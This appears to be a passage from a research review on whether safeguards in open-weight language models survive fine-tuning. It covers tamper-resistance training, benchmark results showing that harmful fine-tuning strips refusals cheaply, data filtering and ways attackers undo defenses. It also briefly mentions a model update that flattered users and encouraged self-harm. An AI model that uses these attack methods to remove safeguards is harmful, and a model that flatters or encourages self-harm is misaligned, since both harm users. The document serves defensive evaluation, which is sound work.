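The data behind a dangerous ability is especially hard to identify. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses, but that a general understanding of how to make a toxic molecule may come from patterns across many documents. If the developer deletes too few of these documents, the model keeps the ability, but deleting too many also removes useful knowledge of chemistry. The standard of matching a model that never saw the data therefore depends on a choice of data that may be partly arbitrary.

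A developer who cares about outputs can filter out unwanted answers, whether or not the weights contain the knowledge. Such filters make mistakes, and people can run an open-weight model without them.

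## Safety fine-tuning: whether refusals survive changes to the weights

Anyone running an open-weight model can easily leave out its filters, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. In most models, that protection comes from safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse but, unlike unlearning, does not aim to delete knowledge. A model that reliably refuses a question can therefore still contain the information needed to answer it.

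### What safety fine-tuning changes

When someone asks a newly trained model how to make a poison, it gives a high probability to the opening words of a useful answer because it has learned from chemistry texts. The simplest kind of safety fine-tuning trains the model on many such requests, each paired with a refusal, until a refusal becomes the most probable reply. Developers also have people compare pairs of replies, train a second model to predict which reply people prefer, and use its scores to reward the first model. Neither method requires the model to lose any of its knowledge of chemistry. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the reward-based method at best suppresses unwanted behavior.

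Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early account of why in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked with small models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter, say *a*, appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count *b* instead, using strings in which the *b*s always outnumbered the *a*s by the same amount. The model could get every answer right by still counting the *a*s and adding that amount.

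Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually added a "wrapper" over a model's existing ability and rarely changed the ability itself. Disabling a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, could bring the old behavior back. They warned that fine-tuning a model for a seemingly unrelated purpose might accidentally remove its safety wrapper. Their evidence came from artificial tasks and from models trained on simple stories, so it was still a hypothesis that refusals in commercial models were wrappers too.

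### Training against simulated attacks

If refusals are a thin layer, a developer can try to make the layer harder to remove. Tamper resistance is the amount of work it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights, and the usual way to increase it is to rehearse the attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a method called TAR, which works roughly like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard.
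2. Make a copy and fine-tune it as an attacker would.
3. Measure how far the attack has undone the safeguard in the copy.
4. Adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while also training it to keep its general abilities.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights *θ* that minimize

*λ*<sub>TR</sub> × (average of *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*))) + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*).

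Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the two *λ*s set how much each term counts. *L*<sub>TR</sub> is high when the attack has worked, and *L*<sub>retain</sub> is high when the model has lost general ability.

TAR's results depend heavily on the choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub>. When its developers trained the model to make the attacker's error large, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell back. For dangerous knowledge, they did better by training the attacked copy to spread its probability as evenly as possible across all possible next tokens. That target also avoids the flaw that let Hu and colleagues read postcodes from the bottom of a model's ranking, because a ranking of equally likely tokens carries no information.

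TAR's developers tested it against up to 28 attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps. After the attacks, the model got 31.3% of biosecurity questions right on average, compared with 57.7% for a model protected by the unlearning method RMU and 25% for guessing. But even before any attack, TAR cut the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this kind of training protects only as well as the simulated attacker is strong. A natural response is to simulate longer attacks, which is expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper way, called PATCHER. It runs one long simulated attack, records the total change *δ* that the attack made to the weights, and reuses that change for many steps of defensive training. Each step lowers

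*α* × loss(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) × loss(*θ*),

where the loss is the model's error on safe replies. The first term keeps the model safe after the attack and the second keeps it safe before. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection and attacks of 300 steps gave much more, but the gains shrank beyond that.

PATCHER's developers then attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps. After ordinary safety training, the attacked model gave harmful answers to 56.0% of the requests in one test set, and with PATCHER it did so for 18.2%. The harmful examples in this attack came from the same collection as those in the simulated attacks. With examples from another collection, the figures were 76.1% without PATCHER and 71.4% with it, so the defense made little difference. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

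Some defenses train a model so that learning harmful behavior also damages its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call this strategy self-destruction. They surveyed 15 defenses, most of which instead try to stop the model from learning the harmful behavior. All 15 are built around a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Once the model is released, a real attacker does not have to stay within those limits.

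### TamperBench

Builders of defenses have mostly chosen their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of change. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defense. Six of the changes involved fine-tuning on harmful examples, two involved fine-tuning on harmless ones, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

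An attack can fail just because the attacker picked a bad setting, such as the size of each training step. For each model and kind of change, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the most harmful result, running 7,560 trials in all. They counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, fell by no more than a tenth, for example from 45% to 40.5%. Without that limit, the search could select models too damaged to be useful. When it maximized harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

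An automated grader scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of change. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmful examples was consistently effective, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 depending on the kind of fine-tuning. Altering the models' internal activity had a fairly mild effect on the larger models.

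The added defenses made little difference. The table compares the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the two defended versions that showed some improvement. The CRL defense changes how the model represents harmful text internally.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before any attack | Worst-case harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | 0.76 |

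TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. Even with a grader that was more flexible about format, the TAR model got only 24% of the MMLU-Pro questions right.

TAR's benefit may be larger than the worst case suggests. A second automated grader gave the TAR model an average harmfulness of 0.41 across the harmful attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This average is somewhat relevant to the risk from a typical attacker, but it matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone can attack the model repeatedly and keep the best result.

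Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and harmful fine-tuning still worked.

Several of these defenses had been designed to resist weaker attackers, so the researchers tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defenses against it. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that a simulated harmful step makes little progress. With tuned settings, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under full-strength fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses. A builder who had tested only the weakened attack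 on Qwen3-8B could have honestly reported that the safeguard held.

TamperBench's main tests covered small models. In preliminary checks on larger ones, harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the scores of their 8-billion-weight relatives under the same kind of attack. These checks are limited evidence because they covered only two models and very few kinds of attack, but they do not suggest that larger models are better protected. TamperBench also tested only defenses that make a model refuse, and a model that never learned the dangerous material might behave differently.

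### Thousands of steps or several hundred

TamperBench was a second-party test of most of these defenses, meaning that the testers had not built them. Two of the testers had, however, helped build CRL, which did not hold either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review that first appeared in September 2025, notes that builders often report that a defense resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defenses have held for only around several hundred steps in second-party tests. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) gave a lower figure, "a couple hundred at best".

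These figures use different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps with 8 examples per step, but only about 156 steps with 64. Both findings could therefore be correct, since a defense that resists 10,000 examples could still fail after several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which hides this problem.

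For TAR the units do match, since its developers counted steps. They claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" in one version of their abstract and "hundreds of steps" in another. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports new tests of TAR and a similar defense, RepNoise. Small changes to the original test setups, of the kind an attacker would routinely try, made both much less effective, and some results contradicted the developers' claims of durability. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the changes included a new random seed, a different training program and different fine-tuning data.

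Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defenses to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, which took 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three step sizes, for 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the largest step size, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

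But "more harmful" covers a wide range, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. A defense called VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout. Before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on a test of general ability, against 0.664 for the undefended version, so here too the protection came with a large loss of ability. In another model defended with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is roughly what a self-destructing defense aims for. The researchers ran each attack with a single random seed, and they can't say whether VAA would have protected Zephyr in a longer attack.

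A defense can also fail another team's test because that team implemented it badly. One of the seven defenses in TamperBench ruined the Llama models, but Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, and they suspected the data or the settings. Zloczower and colleagues adapted one of their six defenses from a different task. These problems weaken the evidence against particular defenses, but they do not explain the TAR result in the table above, because Hossain and colleagues used the weights that TAR's developers published.

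Even a defense that resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps might not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable training data could be harder. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

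### Fine-tuning with no harmful intent

The two harmless kinds of fine-tuning in TamperBench also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of ability. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the harmful attacks. CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26, a better result than it had against the attacks. These scores come from the most harmful of the settings tried, so an ordinary business that fine-tunes a model would usually see its refusals weaken less.

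This is the accidental loss of refusals that Jain and colleagues had warned about. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records gives it thousands of examples of answering questions and perhaps none of refusing. Each training step changes the weights in whatever way helps the model answer, and nothing in the data keeps those changes from weakening its refusals.

The stage of training at which a model learns something may affect how well that knowledge survives later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on general web text, then on a specialty such as music, and finally on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. Some of the models had also seen part of the music data during the first stage. After the second stage, these models predicted music text about as well as the others,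 but forgot less of it when trained on chemistry.

If refusals behave the same way, a developer could make them last longer by starting safety training earlier, and a test on the day of release would not reveal the difference. But Feng and colleagues' main experiments did not involve refusals, and the later training was not designed to erase what the model had learned earlier, whereas an attacker's would be.

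### What changes when the weights stay closed

Users of a closed model can't alter its weights, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, so they can't use the attacks in TamperBench. They can still try to talk the model out of refusing, but the developer can respond with filters or close their accounts. The developer can also replace a faulty version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when the model began to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm after an update in April 2025.

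Casper counted about 7,000 open models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. An attacker may therefore not need to do any training.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, so keeping the weights private does not fully protect the model's refusals. The company can screen the training data, but Hossain and colleagues cite research in which attackers designed data that passed the screening and still made the model harmful.

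The developer of a closed model can therefore make the useful claim that customers cannot undo its safeguards through the service, even if the model's refusals would not survive fine-tuning. It can support this claim with tests of its filters, its monitoring and any fine-tuning it offers. The claim holds only while the weights stay secret, just as an encrypted file is protected only while its key stays secret. If someone stole the weights, the only remaining protection would be whatever tamper resistance the developer had built into them.

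Evidence on whether an open-weight model's refusals survive changes to its weights has to come from attacks on those weights, and developers rarely publish any. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

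## Filtering training data: how hard missing knowledge is to add back

Unlearning and the defenses in TamperBench start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model never saw the dangerous text, its weights should hold nothing for an attacker to recover, so the relearning tests that bring back suppressed facts should fail. The attacker would have to find suitable text and train the model on it.

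### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 biology documents collected by the makers of the WMDP benchmark. A small classifier then decided whether to remove each training document that contained two or more of the terms. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed all such documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining.

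The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they performed at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents. They report that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as the best defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

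The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. They point out that people who can search for the right passage could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is weaker for a long project in which a model would have to combine many passages.

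O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The text to train on is likely to cost far more. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The protection from filtering may therefore depend mostly on how hard it is to get suitable text.

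### When the missing data is public

Protein language models are a case where the data is easy to get. They learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and their developers usually release the weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a full collection of proteins and others on one without viral proteins.

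Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every size. The most expensive model to fine-tune, with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. This excludes the cost of finding the sequences, which is small because most are public.

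The filtered models could also recover some of their lost performance by training on permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model in predictions for viral proteins, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

### What a filter lets through

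Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In a collection with a million hazardous documents, such a classifier would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.2 million harmless ones.

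Shilov and colleagues tested how much it matters when a filter misses forbidden text. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the models became much better at Spanish. Their alternative reserves a few of the model's weights for the forbidden subject. Text labeled as forbidden can change only those weights, and the developer sets them to zero after training. Forbidden text that the labeling missed tends to change the same weights, so setting them to zero also removes much of what the model learned from that text.

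They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. They then counted how much biology text it took to bring each version back to the level of an ordinary model:

| Method | Fine-tuning text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
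| Reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Filtering out three more subjects increased the attacker's work by only 8%. The reserved weights worked as well as the broader filter and let the model keep its knowledge of the other subjects, but training took about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

A mostly harmless document can also contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" means something different in medicine than in computer security. They replaced the flagged tokens with a neutral marker and did not train the model to predict them. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because models of the size they could train, between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights,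 learn too little about weapons to test.

Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while reducing ability in biology less. Its advantage also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how bad the model is at medicine at release, not how much effort an attacker would need to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford measured that separately. Bringing the largest token-filtered model back to the unfiltered level took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as undoing RMU, so by this measure token filtering was almost nine times as durable as document filtering.

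Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, even though filtering could have made that subject harder for the model to recognize. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates.

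### Training against the removed text

A developer can also use the documents a filter removes during training. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained models on filtered text, again with medicine as the forbidden subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

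They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression | Gain from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
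| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

The gain grew with model size, and general ability barely declined. Ability in biology declined more, since biology overlaps with medicine. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used a weaker setting for the largest, so the exact trend is uncertain.

Every model still recovered, and the 2.09 million tokens amount to only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. The amounts in this table are far below the 85 million tokens that Shilov and colleagues needed to undo document filtering in a smaller model. The two teams used different text and different attacks, and such choices can evidently change the number of tokens needed by a factor of hundreds. A developer who quotes the number of tokens a safeguard withstood should name the attack used.

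Suppression also gives up the original argument for filtering, that the model never trained on the dangerous text. A suppressed model has trained on that text to get worse at it, and its weights may still hold information about it. After gradient ascent, Hu and colleagues could read private details from the bottom of a model's ranking. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery only by fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether a similar method would work on their models. Those models may well contain more information about the forbidden documents than filtered ones, even though they take longer to retrain.

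### A rewrite that changed the comparison

In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues challenged the best-known evidence for filtering. They took two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter, and rewrote some of the weights without changing any output. This took little compute and required no training or data. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and tested them on 100 others.

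| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the rewrite, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions it had trained on. On new questions, the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6. With a different version of the rewrite, the unfiltered model needed 225 updates to reach 60% on the training questions, compared with 150 for the original filtered model. A developer could therefore make a model look resistant without filtering anything.

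The figures are averages of three runs per model, each with 293 updates, or one pass over the questions. Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the resistance in Deep Ignorance is simply an artifact of how the weights are written, but later limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. Their evidence supports the narrower statement. They did not repeat the attack with 10,000 steps on scientific text. They also sped up only the filtered model, so we do not know whether an attacker could have sped up the unfiltered one too and restored the gap.

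Some of the improvement may also come from learning how the test works instead of learning biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, and they removed questions that a model could guess from the options alone. Rosati and colleagues used the full set.

An earlier test had also found that filtering resisted fine-tuning for far fewer than 10,000 steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered Deep Ignorance model with different step sizes. With the largest, its WMDP biology score rose from 40.8% to 61.8% in about 126 steps. With the next largest, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. Nine other defenses, all on a different base model, lasted between 20 and 66 steps at the largest step size. Filtering still lasted longest, but by a factor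 of about two over the next-best defense instead of more than ten.

### Stored information and speed of recovery

A rewrite that leaves a model's outputs unchanged, and that anyone can reverse, neither adds nor removes knowledge, but it can still change how fast the model learns. The one-weight model of Rosati and colleagues, which illustrated suppression at the start of this reference, also shows how this can happen.

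With a step size of 0.1, a harmful example whose label is +1 or −1 leaves a trace of size 0.1 in the weight. Training on 49 safe examples then shrinks the trace to

0.1 × 0.9<sup>49</sup> ≈ 0.0006.

Its sign still reveals the label.

Now suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.1, until the output is within 0.1 of the label. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so if the trace has size *c*, the attacker needs the smallest *s* for which

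(1 − *c*) × 0.9<sup>*s*</sup> ≤ 0.1.

- If the harmful example came before the 49 safe ones, *c* is 0.0006 and the attack takes 22 steps.
- If it came after them, *c* is 0.1 and the attack takes 21 steps.
- If a filter removed it, *c* is 0 and the attack takes 22 steps.

Attacking the model that kept the label takes as long as attacking the model that never saw it, so attack time alone cannot show which model is which.

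Rosati and colleagues' case of one-step recovery without any stored information can be worked through in the same way. The input *X* is +1 or −1, and the forbidden skill is to repeat it. The model outputs *a* × *X*, and the developer releases it with *a* = 0. It then gives 0 for every input, so nobody can learn anything about the right answer from its output. The training error is

½(*a* − 1)²,

whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model is right every time.

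A small change to this model can prevent ordinary training from restoring the skill. Suppose the output is *a* × *b* × *X*. The model outputs 0 for every input whether the developer releases it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 or with both weights at 0. In the first case, one training step restores the skill, as before. In the second, the slope for each weight is 0 because it is multiplied by the other weight, so ordinary training never moves either one. An attacker who looked at the weights could get past this by setting *b* to 1 by hand before training.

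Evidence about what a model stores therefore does not settle how quickly it can recover missing knowledge, or vice versa. A perfect filter ensures that the weights hold nothing from the removed documents, but it does not set a minimum on how long the model takes to learn the same material later. These examples rule out a general guarantee of slow recovery, but they are far simpler than a language model and do not show that filtered models recover in one step. In the experiments on language models above, filtering usually did slow the attacker down.

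### A limit on methods that only slow training

If how fast a model learns is separate from what it already knows, a developer could try to control that speed directly by making the weights hard to train while leaving the model's knowledge intact. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues studied the limits of this approach.

How large a training step can be depends on how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Take a single weight *θ* with error ½*Lθ*², where *L* measures the curvature. A step of size *η* multiplies the weight by

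1 − *ηL*.

If the step size times the curvature, *ηL*, is more than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training breaks down. Any step size below 2 works when the curvature is 1, but the limit falls to 0.000002 when the curvature is a million. Computers store weights with limited precision, so changes that small can have almost no effect.

SpecDef is a defense that makes the curvature of a finished model as large as the developer likes while leaving its outputs almost unchanged. When the setting was strong enough, fine-tuning a protected model with 8 billion weights ruined the model before it could relearn the dangerous knowledge, at every step size tested.

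They then proved that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it by making the model larger. If the largest stretching factor in the model's layers is *M*, a model about *k* times as large can do the same job with a largest factor of only

*M*<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

Doubling the model's size reduces a factor of a million to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the factor to 100. The developer can make the defense a thousand times stronger at almost no cost, but this adds only a modest amount to the attacker's costs.

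An experiment on a small model with 360 million weights fitted this pattern. The attacker had to make the protected model about 4 times as large at a strength of 100,000 and about 10 times as large at 10 million. At the higher strength, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter a hobbyist, but the researchers do not expect it to stop a government.

The proof covers methods that slow training by increasing curvature, under standard assumptions about how the network is built. The paper extends the conclusion to any method that works only by slowing training. This extension is less certain than the theorem because it relies partly on earlier research suggesting that other ways of slowing training, such as trapping the model in a bad solution, do not work well.

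Filtering can slow an attacker even if the filtered model is easy to train, because the attacker still needs data to train it on. The theorem does not address this need for data. It was no obstacle for the protein models, because the missing sequences were public. Getting the data could be most of the work when the knowledge is hard to find or needs an expert to write down, but O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how much effort it takes to build a dataset that works.

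## Whether past failures of anonymization are evidence about AI safeguards

A court filing and a taxi dataset have little in common with a language model, so their failures count as evidence about AI safeguards only through an argument by analogy:

1. People have often claimed that nobody could reverse a change, and have often been wrong.
2. The claims failed for identifiable reasons. Attackers had few candidates to test, the change left traces, side information filled the gaps, or searching became cheaper.
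3. AI safeguards share enough of these weaknesses.
4. Claims that nobody can undo an AI safeguard therefore deserve less confidence than the people making them express.

Even if the argument from past anonymization failures works, it applies only to claims that go beyond their evidence. O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering withstood 10,000 training steps and conceded that this was not very many, so readers have little reason to discount their claim.

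### What a list of failures leaves out

Famous cases of broken anonymization don't show how often anonymization fails, because people rarely write about datasets that nobody has broken. Suppose researchers had broken 14 of 1,000 anonymized datasets. The failure rate could be as low as 1.4% if they had tried to break all 1,000, or close to 100% if they had tried only those 14.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) screened 1,522 articles and found 14 attacks. In the 11 attacks where the total number of records was known, the attackers identified 26% of the records on average (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 47.8%). For health data alone, the average was 34% (95% confidence interval 0 to 74.4%).

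These averages do not measure how often anonymization fails, because the review included only studies in which the attackers had identified somebody. The averages also depend on what the attackers were trying to do. The AOL case counts as 1 person out of 657,000, but the reporters stopped looking once they had found Thelma Arnold. In another case, an expert witness in a lawsuit identified 18 of 20 cancer patients.

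El Emam and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies it would take to change the average success rate. Another 23 studies with a success rate of 10% would have lowered it significantly, and 65 with a rate of 30% would have raised it. El Emam and colleagues considered it plausible that enough unpublished studies existed to raise or lower the average.

Successful attacks can also go unreported. Some attackers keep quiet, and *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) mentions that journals regularly reject re-identification papers for being too simple. A later survey, *A Survey on Privacy of Health Data Lifecycle* (2023), cites a count of 55 successful re-identifications, but without a total to compare it with.

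### Whether the broken datasets had been anonymized properly

Some critics accept that the famous datasets failed but deny that this discredits anonymization. *Has there been a failure of anonymization?* (Dissent, 2009) reposted one such reply to Ohm. Its writer said that Massachusetts and AOL had both done "a lousy job" and that nobody had ever re-identified a properly anonymized database.

El Emam and colleagues supported this view by counting attacks, using US health privacy rules as their benchmark. One option under those rules, called Safe Harbor, requires the publisher to remove 18 kinds of detail, including full dates and, in most areas, the last two digits of the ZIP code. Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met an existing standard. One of these was on health records, and it correctly identified 2 of 15,000, or 0.013%. The researchers had a professional interest in the question.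 El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, disclosed that all four did consulting work on de-identification and that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics.

In a 2014 report, Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro defended anonymization partly by pointing out that the Netflix researchers had identified only 2 of 480,189 subscribers. Narayanan and Felten replied that it was "silly" to calculate a risk from a proof of concept. They wrote that if someone made a video showing how to defeat a car's security system, nobody would be reassured to hear that only one car in a million had been broken into so far.

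El Emam and Arbuckle replied in *De-Identification* that the comparison is wrong because re-identification is a matter of probability. An attacker who finds one person in a dataset cannot necessarily find the others, just as a drug that cures one patient will not necessarily cure the next.

The two sides also disagreed about the Heritage Health Prize records. Narayanan had estimated that up to 12.5% of the patients were vulnerable to re-identification. El Emam and Arbuckle objected that this required an attacker to know seven of a patient's diagnosis codes. About a quarter of the patients had that many, and roughly half of those were unique. They added that Narayanan's test, which the sponsor had commissioned before releasing the data, identified nobody. Narayanan and Felten say this was because no large public database of hospital visits seemed to exist at the time to match against. So the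 test showed that the records were safe from the side information available then, but more could become available later.

The defense that the broken datasets were badly anonymized fits the taxi licence numbers, where better methods were well known. It is weaker for Massachusetts, which released its records before the federal standard existed, and it largely fails for Netflix. El Emam and colleagues point out that Netflix left in the dates of the ratings, which Safe Harbor would not allow. But even without dates, eight ratings of less popular films were enough to identify 84% of subscribers. Narayanan and Felten note that Cavoukian and Castro proposed no method that would have made the Netflix data safe, and that the pair had conceded that anonymization is inadequate for data with very many facts about each person.

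### Tests with a fixed number of targets

A few tests avoid the selection problem because the attackers reported how many people they tried to identify, including those they failed to identify. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) includes two British examples in its review of earlier tests, and also reports a large new test on Google searches.

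| Data | Targets | Correct one-to-one matches |
|---|---|---|
| US health records that met Safe Harbor | 15,000 | 2 (0.013%) |
| Google searches from six EU countries | 98,501 | about 93 (0.094%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey | 50 | 6 (12%), or 12 (24%) with purchased data |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | 50 | 1 (2%), or 14 (28%) with a code for the small area where each person lived |

The Google test concerned data that EU law requires the company to share with rival search engines. The European Commission's rules avoid AOL's main mistake by breaking each person's history into fragments of at most three related searches. They also remove the time of day and any search containing a name or term that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for in the past 13 months. The researchers mostly targeted people who had appeared at public events, such as conference speakers, and Google staff checked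 the suspected matches. On average, each confirmed match took about three hours of work and cost €105.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, but the low rate did not help Google's appeal against the order. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google was appealing because it considered the anonymization insufficient. A real attacker could also do better, since d'Entremont and colleagues did not target anyone they knew and had no search logs of their own to compare.

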